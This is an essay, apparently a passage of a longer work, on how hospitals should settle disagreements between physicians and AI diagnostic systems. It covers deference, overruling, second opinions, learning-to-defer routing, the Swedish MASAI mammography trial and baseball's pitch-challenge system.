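Those who want to give the robot authority have to show that it meets the conditions on record and outcome. Once they have, anyone who wants an exception has to show that humans are right often enough in that kind of disagreement, given the harms on each side. The hospital should settle this in advance, because a physician with a few minutes to act can't settle it then.

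One way to test whether physicians can tell when the robot is wrong is to have them record their flags and reasons while the robot's recommendation still prevails, then compare the flags and the recommendations with the final diagnoses. The test needs enough flags to rule out luck. A physician whose flags were no better than a coin toss would still be right at least four times out of six about a third of the time, but at least 40 times out of 60 less than 1% of the time. The method works better for diagnoses than for treatments, because a later scan can show whether the aorta was torn, but nobody can see how the patient would have fared on a different treatment.

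Collecting flags in this way also means letting the robot prevail in some cases where the physician is right. That would be hard to defend when the physician is relying on a finding whose meaning doctors already know from other evidence. If a man has unequal pulses, for example, a hospital can let the physician withhold a clot-dissolving drug without first collecting data on 60 of its own patients. It needs that data when the physician reports only a bad feeling, unless wrongly giving the drug would be so much worse than wrongly withholding it that even a doubtful objection should stop the treatment.

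## Deferring, overruling or asking a third expert

When a team has time to compare reasons, it doesn't have to rely on track records alone. Two doctors who disagree about a scan can look at it together and explain what they see. Medical ethicists are divided over what a doctor should do when he or she disagrees with a machine. Some would have the doctor defer to it, some would let the doctor overrule it, and others would bring in another doctor.

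The problem will persist as machines improve. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (2026) that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians don't know how to use advice that conflicts with what they already believe.

### Epistemic peers

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists study the same scan, and one sees a tumour where the other sees a scar. At least one of them is wrong, and neither has any reason yet to think the mistake is the other's. On the "equal-weight view", each should therefore give both opinions the same weight and become less confident in their own.

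Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply this view to medical second opinions. A doctor who gives a second opinion should take as much care as if it were the first, so the doctor in charge can't dismiss it without a reason. The two then discuss the case until one persuades the other or they find they need more evidence.

A machine is hard to treat as a peer. It often has different evidence from the doctor's, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) add in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that the usual marks of a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to it. Kempt and Nagel worry mainly that it doesn't respond to reasons. A doctor could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible, but the output would then only confirm what the doctor already thought. Some software shows which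 features of a case most influenced the output, but the doctor still has to interpret those features as reasons and may read their own assumptions into them.

Kempt and Nagel wrote about systems that detect patterns. A doctor can argue with a more recent language model, which will give reasons and may change its answer. This looks more like a discussion between peers, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, and a bad argument may change the model's answer as readily as a good one.

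A doctor can learn from something that isn't a peer. A thermometer can't discuss its reading, but a high reading should still make a doctor reconsider whether a patient has a fever. So even if a machine isn't a peer, that doesn't settle how much weight its recommendation deserves.

### Deferring to the machine

Pozzi and colleagues group two papers as "the deference approach", although they make different claims. Bjerring and Busch (2021) suppose that the machine is better than the doctor. They argue that a doctor ought to believe what the evidence best supports, and that if she does, she will adopt the machine's verdict. This is the track-record argument applied to beliefs. But they present her deference as a problem, because she will also be "violating central tenets of patient-centered medicine", and they fear a new kind of paternalism. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may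 sometimes excuse her for departing from the machine's advice.

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a patient's skin differently, with similar confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them, even without assuming that it is more accurate, because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. But they say it is difficult to decide how much weight to give its output without knowing how the algorithm reached it. They also worry that doctors will become reluctant to make their own diagnoses, especially of rare diseases, if a machine can contradict them.

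They treat the algorithm as something like a panel of experts. But it may have learned the mistakes those experts share, and its record could be worse than this dermatologist's.

Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about machines outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one part of a good decision. The first objection is a reason to demand better evidence before deferring to a machine, but not to reject deference when that evidence exists. The second is more lasting and still divides the medical profession. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a recent article in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that AI could deliver better care than doctors, even those who use AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

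### Letting the doctor overrule

Most official guidance favours the doctor. The American Medical Association wants a human who can override the machine in nearly all medical decisions. According to epocrates, a new position paper from the American College of Physicians states that AI must respect and promote physicians' independent judgement. Apart from legal duties, the main arguments are that a doctor can catch the machine's errors, decide quickly and answer to the patient. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several patients and cardiologists also thought that professionals should always check the machine and overrule it when necessary.

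Pozzi and colleagues complain that guidance giving doctors the right to overrule AI "when necessary" doesn't tell them when to use it. They cite an accident on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously hurt after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They found no similar documented case involving medical AI, though researchers have hardly looked for one.

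Doctors may overrule an algorithm too often or too rarely. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It also reports that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. But overruling creates work and risk for the doctor. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, but a doctor who rejects it has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and bear the consequences if the tool was right.

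*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives some evidence of how well doctors choose between their own diagnosis and an AI's. Ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 assessments of images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Rejecting the AI's diagnosis therefore gained 33 correct diagnoses and lost at most 71, since both may have been wrong in some of those cases. The doctors saw only images, so they couldn't use the information that defenders of overruling value most, such as a patient's own account.

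### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise they call the rule of disagreement. The doctor makes a diagnosis and then consults the machine. The doctor has to get a second opinion from another doctor only if the machine's diagnosis conflicts with their own. In German breast screening, a second expert routinely checks the first one's diagnosis. Under the rule, a machine could do that checking, and the hospital would need the second expert only when the machine and the first expert disagreed.

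Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel think the first doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This is a good reason to call someone else if there is time. If there isn't, the doctor should still consider the diagnosis, because the colleague's death didn't make it less likely to be right.

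We can test the rule's accuracy on the invented pair from earlier, a 90% robot and a 70% doctor with independent errors. In 1,000 decisions they agree 660 times and are right in 630 of those cases. A second doctor settles the other 340. If this doctor is also right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the team gets 0.7 × 340 = 238 of the disputes right. That makes 868 correct decisions in total, or 86.8%, which is far better than the first doctor's 70% but worse than the robot's 90%.

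The robot alone is right in 270 of the 340 disputes, so the team beats it only if the second doctor is right in more than about 79% of them. In 130 cases the two doctors agree with each other but not with the robot, and the robot is right in 81 of these, so even the doctors' combined opinion isn't enough to outweigh the robot's.

The rule compares better with the robot alone when the robot is less accurate. If the robot is right with probability *p* and the two doctors are each right 70% of the time, the team's accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42*p*, which is higher than *p* whenever the robot is right less than about 84% of the time.

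| Robot alone | Disputes per 1,000 decisions | Team under the rule | What the second doctor needs on disputes to match the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 78.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 380 | 82.6% | 63% |
| 90% | 340 | 86.8% | 79% |

So the rule suits a machine that is about as good as the doctors, and becomes a handicap once the machine is much better.

These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy in one respect, because doctors tend to find the same cases hard. If the second doctor is still right 70% of the time overall, but only half the time when the first doctor is wrong, the accuracy of the team with the 90% robot falls to 82%. In other respects the figures understate the rule's accuracy, because a second doctor can examine the patient, order a test or suggest a diagnosis that nobody had considered. A second doctor who knows the robot's record can also take it into account,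 and siding with the robot every time would bring the team up to 90%.

The arithmetic also does not account for Kempt and Nagel's main aim, which is to have a person who can give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. They never claim that the rule produces the most correct diagnoses. But in the example, the rule leads to 32 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than following the robot, and it requires 340 consultations. Kempt and Nagel accept that the rule loses some of the machine's speed, and that where no doctor is available, the need for care outweighs their concern about responsibility.

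### When the doctor and the machine agree

In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand (2022) dispute the other half of the rule, which lets a doctor act without a second opinion when the machine agrees. A doctor and a machine can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand therefore argue that a doctor has to justify relying on an agreement just as much as going against a disagreement. If a conflict requires a second doctor, so does an agreement, but then every case needs two doctors and the machine only adds work.

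They are right that agreement isn't proof, but they go too far in treating agreement and disagreement alike. When the invented doctor and the 90% robot agree, both are wrong in 30 of 660 cases, or 4.5%. When they disagree, following the robot is the better choice, but it is still wrong in 70 of 340 cases, or 21%. A hospital with few spare doctors should have them review the disagreements. Reviewing the agreements would take almost twice as many consultations and could correct at most 30 errors.

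The comparison depends on how much the doctor's and the robot's errors overlap. If the doctor also makes every error the robot makes, they agree in 800 cases and are both wrong in 100 of them (12.5%), while the robot is right in every dispute. The rule then sends the second doctor only cases the robot got right, and misses all 100 shared errors. A hospital could estimate the overlap by having a second doctor review a random sample of the cases where the first doctor and the robot agree.

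Agreement can also make a doctor too confident. Pozzi and colleagues cite research that calls this "false confirmation", in which a doctor's mistaken belief is strengthened by a machine that makes the same mistake. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians often became more confident when the AI's information matched a plan they already had. One felt reassured on learning that most clinicians had also decided against giving fluids. Some of the cardiologists interviewed about the heart system said they would rely on it if it confirmed their view. Some added confidence is reasonable, since agreement is evidence, but doctors who trust the machine only when it agrees with them can't use it to correct their mistakes.

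### Which conflicts are worth debating

Some conflicts between a doctor and a machine can be settled without a second doctor. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, illustrate this with three breast cancer patients. In the first case, the doctor makes a mistake by recording the wrong treatment history. In the second, the machine malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In both cases the team should follow the party that did not make the error. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the machine finds early-stage cancer, and neither has made an identifiable error.

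Only the last conflict can be what Kempt and colleagues call a meaningful disagreement. Both positions must be reasonable, and the doctor must recognise the limits of their own knowledge and be able to understand how the machine reached its diagnosis. The two sides may never agree, but there must be something to debate. The doctor then makes the final decision, but needs a reason to reject the machine's diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues call this authority the doctor's "prerogative to be wrong" and base it on the doctor's moral responsibility, not on any claim that the doctor knows better.

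The condition about understanding is the most doubtful. A very accurate machine may pick up a sign of cancer that no doctor can see, and its warning would be worth heeding even if nobody could interpret it. Kempt and colleagues partly allow for this. If a doctor deliberately orders a computer analysis of features that people can't assess, they say, the doctor should expect surprises, and a surprising result can still count as a meaningful disagreement. That seems right, but it means a good reason for using the machine can sometimes replace understanding its output.

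These kinds of conflict can also be hard to tell apart at the time. The machine's finding of early cancer may turn out to be a malfunction. The distinction is most useful as a checklist. Before the doctor calls a colleague, someone should check the patient's file and whether the machine has read the right images.

### The anticoagulation case

Pozzi and colleagues think that deferring, overruling and asking a second doctor all depend on the mistaken assumption that the team must settle every disagreement by deciding who has the greater authority. They test this view on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung.

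Untreated clots in the lung can kill as many as 30% of patients. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, which stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. The clot in this case is small. Small clots may not need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and guidelines don't settle whether to treat them. PE-TER, an imaginary system that hospitals have used for over five years, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with anticoagulants, worries about taking them again.

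PE-TER's recommendations are about as good as those of human doctors, so it isn't an expert robot, and the track-record argument gives Parker no reason to defer to it. There is also reason to doubt its advice here, because Pozzi and colleagues imagine that it compares the patient with others who are stable and generally healthy, even though the patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding.

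Parker and PE-TER may disagree about several things:

- **Evidence.** PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan, while Parker can also see how the patient is coping and hear what they have to say.
- **The weight of the evidence.** Both may know about the earlier bleeding but differ over how much it should count against treatment.
- **Values.** Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Parker's guards against a bleed.

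A doctor and a machine can also agree on the treatment but not on the evidence, or the reverse. They may choose the same drug for different reasons, or accept the same scan and choose different treatments.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that rank is a bad way to settle such disagreements. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard other evidence. So Parker would have to ignore what the patient had told her if she treated PE-TER as an authority, and she could dismiss useful advice if she treated herself as one. Instead, she might reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She could also repeat a test or look for more evidence.

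This is good advice about how Parker should think, but she still makes the decision in every version of the story. Pozzi and colleagues reject rank as a way to settle what to believe, yet they leave formal authority with the doctor. Their proposal therefore seems to improve how the doctor uses the right to overrule rather than replace that right.

Compromise doesn't always work, either. A short course may be a sensible middle option for this patient, but if the experts disagree about whether a man has a heart attack or a torn aorta, it would not be sensible to give him half a dose of a clot-dissolving drug.

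They conclude that no standard protocol should cover every type of disagreement, but a hospital can accept this and still have a protocol for each type. If the parties have different evidence, they should share it or run another test. If they weigh the same evidence differently, records of how similar patients fared may settle part of the dispute, such as how often a full dose causes serious bleeding. If they disagree about which risk is worse, the patient should have the main say, as with the singer who had throat cancer.

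*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns against asking patients to arbitrate between two rival authorities, since they aren't equipped to assess either. The decision should stay with the clinician, who has a duty to act in the patient's interests. But Parker can still explain the two risks and ask which one the patient would rather take, without asking who is the better judge of blood clots. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *EMBRACING HUMAN-AI DISAGREEMENT IN MEDICINE*, leave open whether doctors should always tell patients about a disagreement. When the disagreement depends on values, it is hard to see how the patient could choose without knowing about it.

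Parker may not know which values shape PE-TER's advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) discusses a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose the clinical values built into a machine's recommendations. Nobody had yet collected the data to fill in these labels, so Basu set out to measure how language models respond when patients say what matters to them.

### When time is short

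A second opinion takes time, and anticoagulants have to be given promptly to work. Pozzi and colleagues add that another doctor might recommend a different treatment, leaving Parker with three options instead of two. Even the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI that favours human decisions, requires a human to make the final decision on important matters only "where time and circumstance permit".

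In an emergency, a hospital that tells its staff to live with the uncertainty of an open disagreement has in practice chosen whichever option involves doing nothing. While Parker and PE-TER disagree, the patient gets no drug, which is what Parker recommended. Likewise, the man with crushing chest pain gets no clot-dissolving drug while his team argues, so the physician's view prevails by default.

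The team should decide beforehand what happens when time runs out, based partly on which actions it can undo. Parker can monitor the patient for a while and still give the drug, but she can't undo a serious bleed if the drug causes one. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable default for a stable patient with a small clot, but it is dangerous for a patient who is getting worse. If the machine has a clearly better record on such cases, the presumption in its favour applies instead.

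Some disagreements about values are quick to resolve even in an emergency department. Parker's patient is awake and has already told her about the fear of bleeding.

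## Choosing the decider case by case

Under the rule of disagreement, a doctor looks at every case and a second doctor looks at about a third of them. A team can save much of this work, and avoid the disagreements, by choosing who will decide a case before anyone gives an opinion on it. Function allocation makes this choice for whole kinds of task, while a routing rule sends each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. Machine-learning researchers call training such a rule "learning to defer".

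The rule sends a case to the human when

(human's chance of being right) − (cost of asking) > (machine's chance of being right).

The penalty for asking the human covers their time and any harm from the delay. If a hospital sets it at 0.05, the machine keeps the case unless the human's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than its own.

### What routing can gain and lose

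The 90% robot and the 70% human from earlier might owe those averages to two types of case:

| Type of case | Number | Robot right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 760 (95%) | 530 (66.25%) |
| Unusual | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |

A perfect rule would send all 200 unusual cases to the human and leave the rest to the robot. If asking the human has no drawbacks, the team gets 760 + 170 = 930 cases right, or 93%, and the human looks at only a fifth of all cases. If their errors are independent within each type, the most the pair could get right is about 978, the number of cases in which at least one of them is right. The rule falls short of this because it chooses by type of case, so it sometimes picks the one who is wrong when the other is right.

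Suppose the rule finds only half the unusual cases and also sends the human 100 routine ones. The robot gets 665 of its 700 routine cases right and 70 of its 100 unusual ones. The human gets about 66 of the 100 routine cases right and 85 of the 100 unusual ones. Together they get about 886 of the 1,000 cases right, or 88.6%, which is fewer than the robot would get right if the hospital let it decide every case.

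The loss comes from routine cases that the rule sends to the human. Each one lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2875, while each unusual case sent raises it by only 0.15, so the rule has to send nearly two unusual cases for every routine one to break even. The unusual cases it misses don't add to the loss, because the robot would have decided them anyway.

### Deferring and abstaining

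Engineers have long built machines that give no answer when they are unsure, as Watson did on *Jeopardy!*. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* because they thought that, when a machine works with a person, the decision to hand over a case should also depend on how good the person is at that kind of case.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a machine that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising the kind that has no pigment. A machine that abstains when unsure would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the machine should answer despite its doubts. It should also give the doctor some cases it is fairly sure about, if the doctor knows the illness well. They prove that deferring and abstaining are equivalent only if the person does equally well on every case, which is rarely true of a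 doctor.

### Training the rule

In practice nobody knows the two chances of being right, so a program has to estimate them from past cases. For each case, the method proposed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) needs the information the machine will have, the right answer, and what the human decided.

The program treats "send this to the human" as one more possible answer. It divides a total of 1 among all the answers, including that one, and picks the answer with the largest share. Training adjusts the program to reduce the following penalty, averaged over the past cases:

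−log(share for the right answer) − *m* × log(share for sending it to the human),

where *m* is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. When the human was wrong, only a larger share for the right answer reduces the penalty. When the human was right, a larger share for sending the case on reduces it too.

With enough data and a flexible enough program, each answer's share becomes its chance of being right divided by 1 + *h*, where *h* is the human's chance of being right. The share for sending the case on becomes *h* divided by 1 + *h*. In one of the unusual cases above, the robot's preferred answer gets 0.70/1.85 = 0.38, the other answer gets 0.30/1.85 = 0.16, and sending it on gets 0.85/1.85 = 0.46, so the human gets the case. A hospital can add the cost of asking the human to the penalty for sending a case on.

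A simpler method trains the machine by itself, estimates separately how often the human is right, and gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag object that a machine trained this way can't specialise in the cases that the human gets wrong, as it should if its capacity or training data are limited. On artificial data designed to show this, training the two parts together beat the simpler method by 6.4 percentage points. The advantage was much smaller on some realistic tasks, including a test on offensive tweets, where it was about half a point.

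Records of human decisions are the hardest data to get. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had people's labels for 5,000 small photographs, and only the right answers for another 50,000. They trained a program on the 5,000 to predict when a person would make a mistake, and used its predictions in place of the missing human labels. The team of human and machine was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the human alone and 95.1% for a team that used a simpler method. The machine decided about half the photographs itself and got 99.2% of those right.

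This experiment simulated the human by drawing at random from many people's labels, and the experts in their other tests were even more artificial. Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers, because real decisions were hard to obtain. These experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

Once a hospital starts using the rule, its doctors stop seeing the cases that the machine keeps, so nobody can tell whether they have become better at deciding those cases. Sending the doctors a small random sample of them would help. The doctors may also perform differently when they see only unusual cases than they did when they saw every case.

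Routing can make a team less fair than either of its members. In the test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each decider wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was about 23 percentage points for the machine alone and 3 for a simulated human. When the simpler method routed tweets between them, the gap rose to 45. A hospital would therefore have to check the whole team's errors for each group of patients, even if it has already checked the doctors and the machine separately.

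The penalty stands in for the number of wrong decisions the team makes, which is too hard to minimise directly. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers found in 2023 that minimising the early versions of this penalty might not find a program that makes the team perfect, even when one of the permitted kind exists. The 2025 paper offers stronger guarantees for routing among several experts.

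Other work deals with constraints like those in hospitals. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) considers several experts and a limited budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who are not always available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing records of experts' decisions. The method also controls how much work each expert gets, since a rule could otherwise send every hard case to the best doctor.

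### Weighting both opinions by confidence

A routing rule uses only the opinion of the member who gets the case. The team could instead ask both members every time and give more weight to the more confident one. This works only if their confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In an invented case, the robot puts the chance of a disease at 70% and the human puts it at 15%. If half of such patients have the disease and the two judge independently, the team can multiply their odds:

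(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.41.

These odds correspond to a chance of about 29%. The team sides with the human, who was further from 50%, but it is only 71% sure that the patient is healthy, while the human was 85% sure. The team might order another test because of that doubt.

On yes-or-no questions like this, the pair always adopts the more confident member's answer. If each member's confidence depends only on whether a case is routine or unusual, weighting gives the pair the same 93% as perfect routing. Weighting does better when confidence also varies from patient to patient, for instance because a physician has felt unequal pulses.

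With more than two options, the team can settle on an answer that neither member preferred. Suppose the robot puts the probability of a heart attack at 50%, a torn aorta at 10% and a clot in the lung at 40%, while the physician puts them at 10%, 50% and 40%. If the three were equally likely beforehand, multiplying the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the clot 62% and the other two 19% each.

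These gains require the human to look at all 1,000 cases instead of 200. If both members relied on the same evidence, multiplying counts it twice and makes the team overconfident. A physician who is certain about everything would also win every disagreement. To avoid relying on stated confidence, a hospital can use a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each true answer, how often the physician gave each possible answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work that combines human and machine predictions in this way.

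### Passing control back and forth

So far we have assumed that the human always answers when asked. Suppose instead that the human replies in time in only 80% of the unusual cases, and the rest go undecided. The team then gets 0.8 × 85% = 68% of them right, which is worse than the robot's 70%. If the robot takes back control when the human misses the deadline, the team gets 68% + 0.2 × 70% = 82% right.

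Engineers use the term adjustable autonomy for systems that change who is in control as they work. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe one that they used at the University of Southern California for over six months. Each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found people to give talks. Friday often had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user knew best, but it was a nuisance for the user if Friday kept asking.

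An early version either decided by itself or asked the user and waited. Scerri and colleagues report that it failed dramatically. Waiting for a user who doesn't reply can hold up everybody else, and deciding without asking can lead to serious mistakes. They replaced this one-time choice with a planned sequence of steps. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time if no answer came, and finally decide by itself. To choose a sequence, the software weighed the likely quality of the decision against the drawbacks of interrupting the user, keeping colleagues waiting and changing the schedule.

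Some users wanted to be sure they would make certain decisions themselves, so the engineers let them forbid or require particular actions. The software then handled most transfers of control, within limits the users could set.

Whether to ask a person for help also depends on who else needs that person. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, note that companies such as Amazon and Waymo have robots that call remote human operators when they are at risk or can't make progress. They simulated 100 robots that shared a much smaller number of operators. Their method normally helps robots that have stopped working first, then those most uncertain about what to do, then those most at risk of failing. Operators stay with each robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. For the same human effort, the robots achieved up to 8.8 times as much as they did under the comparison methods.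 A hospital with one specialist on call has a similar problem, because it may make sense to consult the specialist about a patient on a quiet night but not when three others are waiting.

### Mammograms in Sweden

A large randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has tested one form of routing in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to reading with AI or to the region's usual double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms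 scored 8 or higher.

| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers, those found between screenings, are a better test of whether the method misses dangerous ones.

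Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded narrowly, as the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University adds that many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

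The trial can't show how much of this was due to routing, because readers in the AI group also saw the scores and marks. Routing probably explains the saved work, since among the first 80,000 women, 92% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader. It is less likely to explain the extra cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader should have lowered detection. The scores and marks presumably more than made up for that loss.

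The program determined how much attention each mammogram received, but radiologists had the final say over whom to call back. They were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Of the 490 women whom the program put in this group in the early analysis, radiologists called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

A hospital could go further and let the program clear low-risk mammograms by itself. In the early analysis, 30,464 women had scores from 1 to 7, and screening found cancer in six of them. Leaving these mammograms to the program would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings. But some women with low scores might have a lump that the program can't detect on the image. Of the 440 women with scores of 9 or lower whom radiologists called back, 114 had reported symptoms.

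### Balls and strikes

In the Swedish trial, a machine chose how many people would look, and people decided. Major League Baseball introduced a system for the 2026 season that reverses these roles. When a batter doesn't swing, an umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a set zone over home plate and a ball if it didn't. The batter, catcher or pitcher can now challenge the call, and a system of tracking cameras settles it. Each team has two challenges per game and keeps a challenge that succeeds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

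KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, about four per game, and that the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Umpires' overall error rate is much lower, because players challenge only calls they doubt. In the first three weeks, they challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls and won 54% of those challenges, so the machine changed about 1.4% of all such calls.

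Here the players decide which calls go to the machine, and some choose better than others. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. CBS Sports suggests that batters sometimes challenge out of frustration. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to the plate 686 times without challenging a call.

Because each team is limited to two failed challenges, losing one matters more early in the game, when the team may need it later. Players won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings. In the ninth, when there is usually nothing left to save a challenge for, they challenged more often and won only 40%. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have". His advice matches the routing rule because it weighs the stakes of the moment against the risk of losing a challenge. Players may still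 be learning to apply it. The Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters did better in the playoffs than in the regular season.

When a ball or strike call is challenged in baseball, the machine has final authority, and it can overturn the umpire's call over a margin of less than a tenth of an inch. The umpire's call carries more weight in video review of other calls, such as whether a runner was out. Reviewers need clear and convincing evidence to change those calls, and in 2026 they let 28% of challenged calls stand because they lacked it.

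On a pitch nobody challenges, the umpire's call stands even if the cameras would have shown it was wrong. If accuracy were the only aim, the league could let the machine call every pitch. Dave Roberts, who manages the Los Angeles Dodgers, wants the calls to be right but doesn't want the game to lose its human element. He also thinks umpires now concentrate harder because none of them wants to be embarrassed.

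## What happens when the human keeps the final say

In baseball, the machine's call on a challenged pitch is final. Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a doctor, who accepts or overrides the software's recommendation. Letting doctors override the software works better than always following it only if they override it mainly when it is wrong.

Doctors who have the final say can fail in two ways. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice, or to take the lack of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Because doctors tend to check a better machine less, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. Algorithm aversion leads doctors to reject correct advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can cause this aversion. Doctors may also reject correct advice because they are too attached to a first impression.

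Because fixing one failure can worsen the other, a study should measure them separately. For each case, researchers need the human's first answer, the machine's answer, the human's final answer and the right answer. They can then count how often humans switched when they were wrong at first and the machine was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong.

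### Radiologists who misread the evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the chance of disease from past patients' chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray plus a program's predictions, the X-ray plus the patient's clinical history, and all three together. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

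The program agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the program's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they rated a disease very unlikely and reduced it when they were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the radiologists' estimates to a formula:

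log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the program's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the program's prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. An ideal reader would set both *b*, the weight on the program's evidence, and *d*, the weight on their own view, to 1, and would count only evidence they didn't already have. The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they gave the program far too little weight compared with their own view. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

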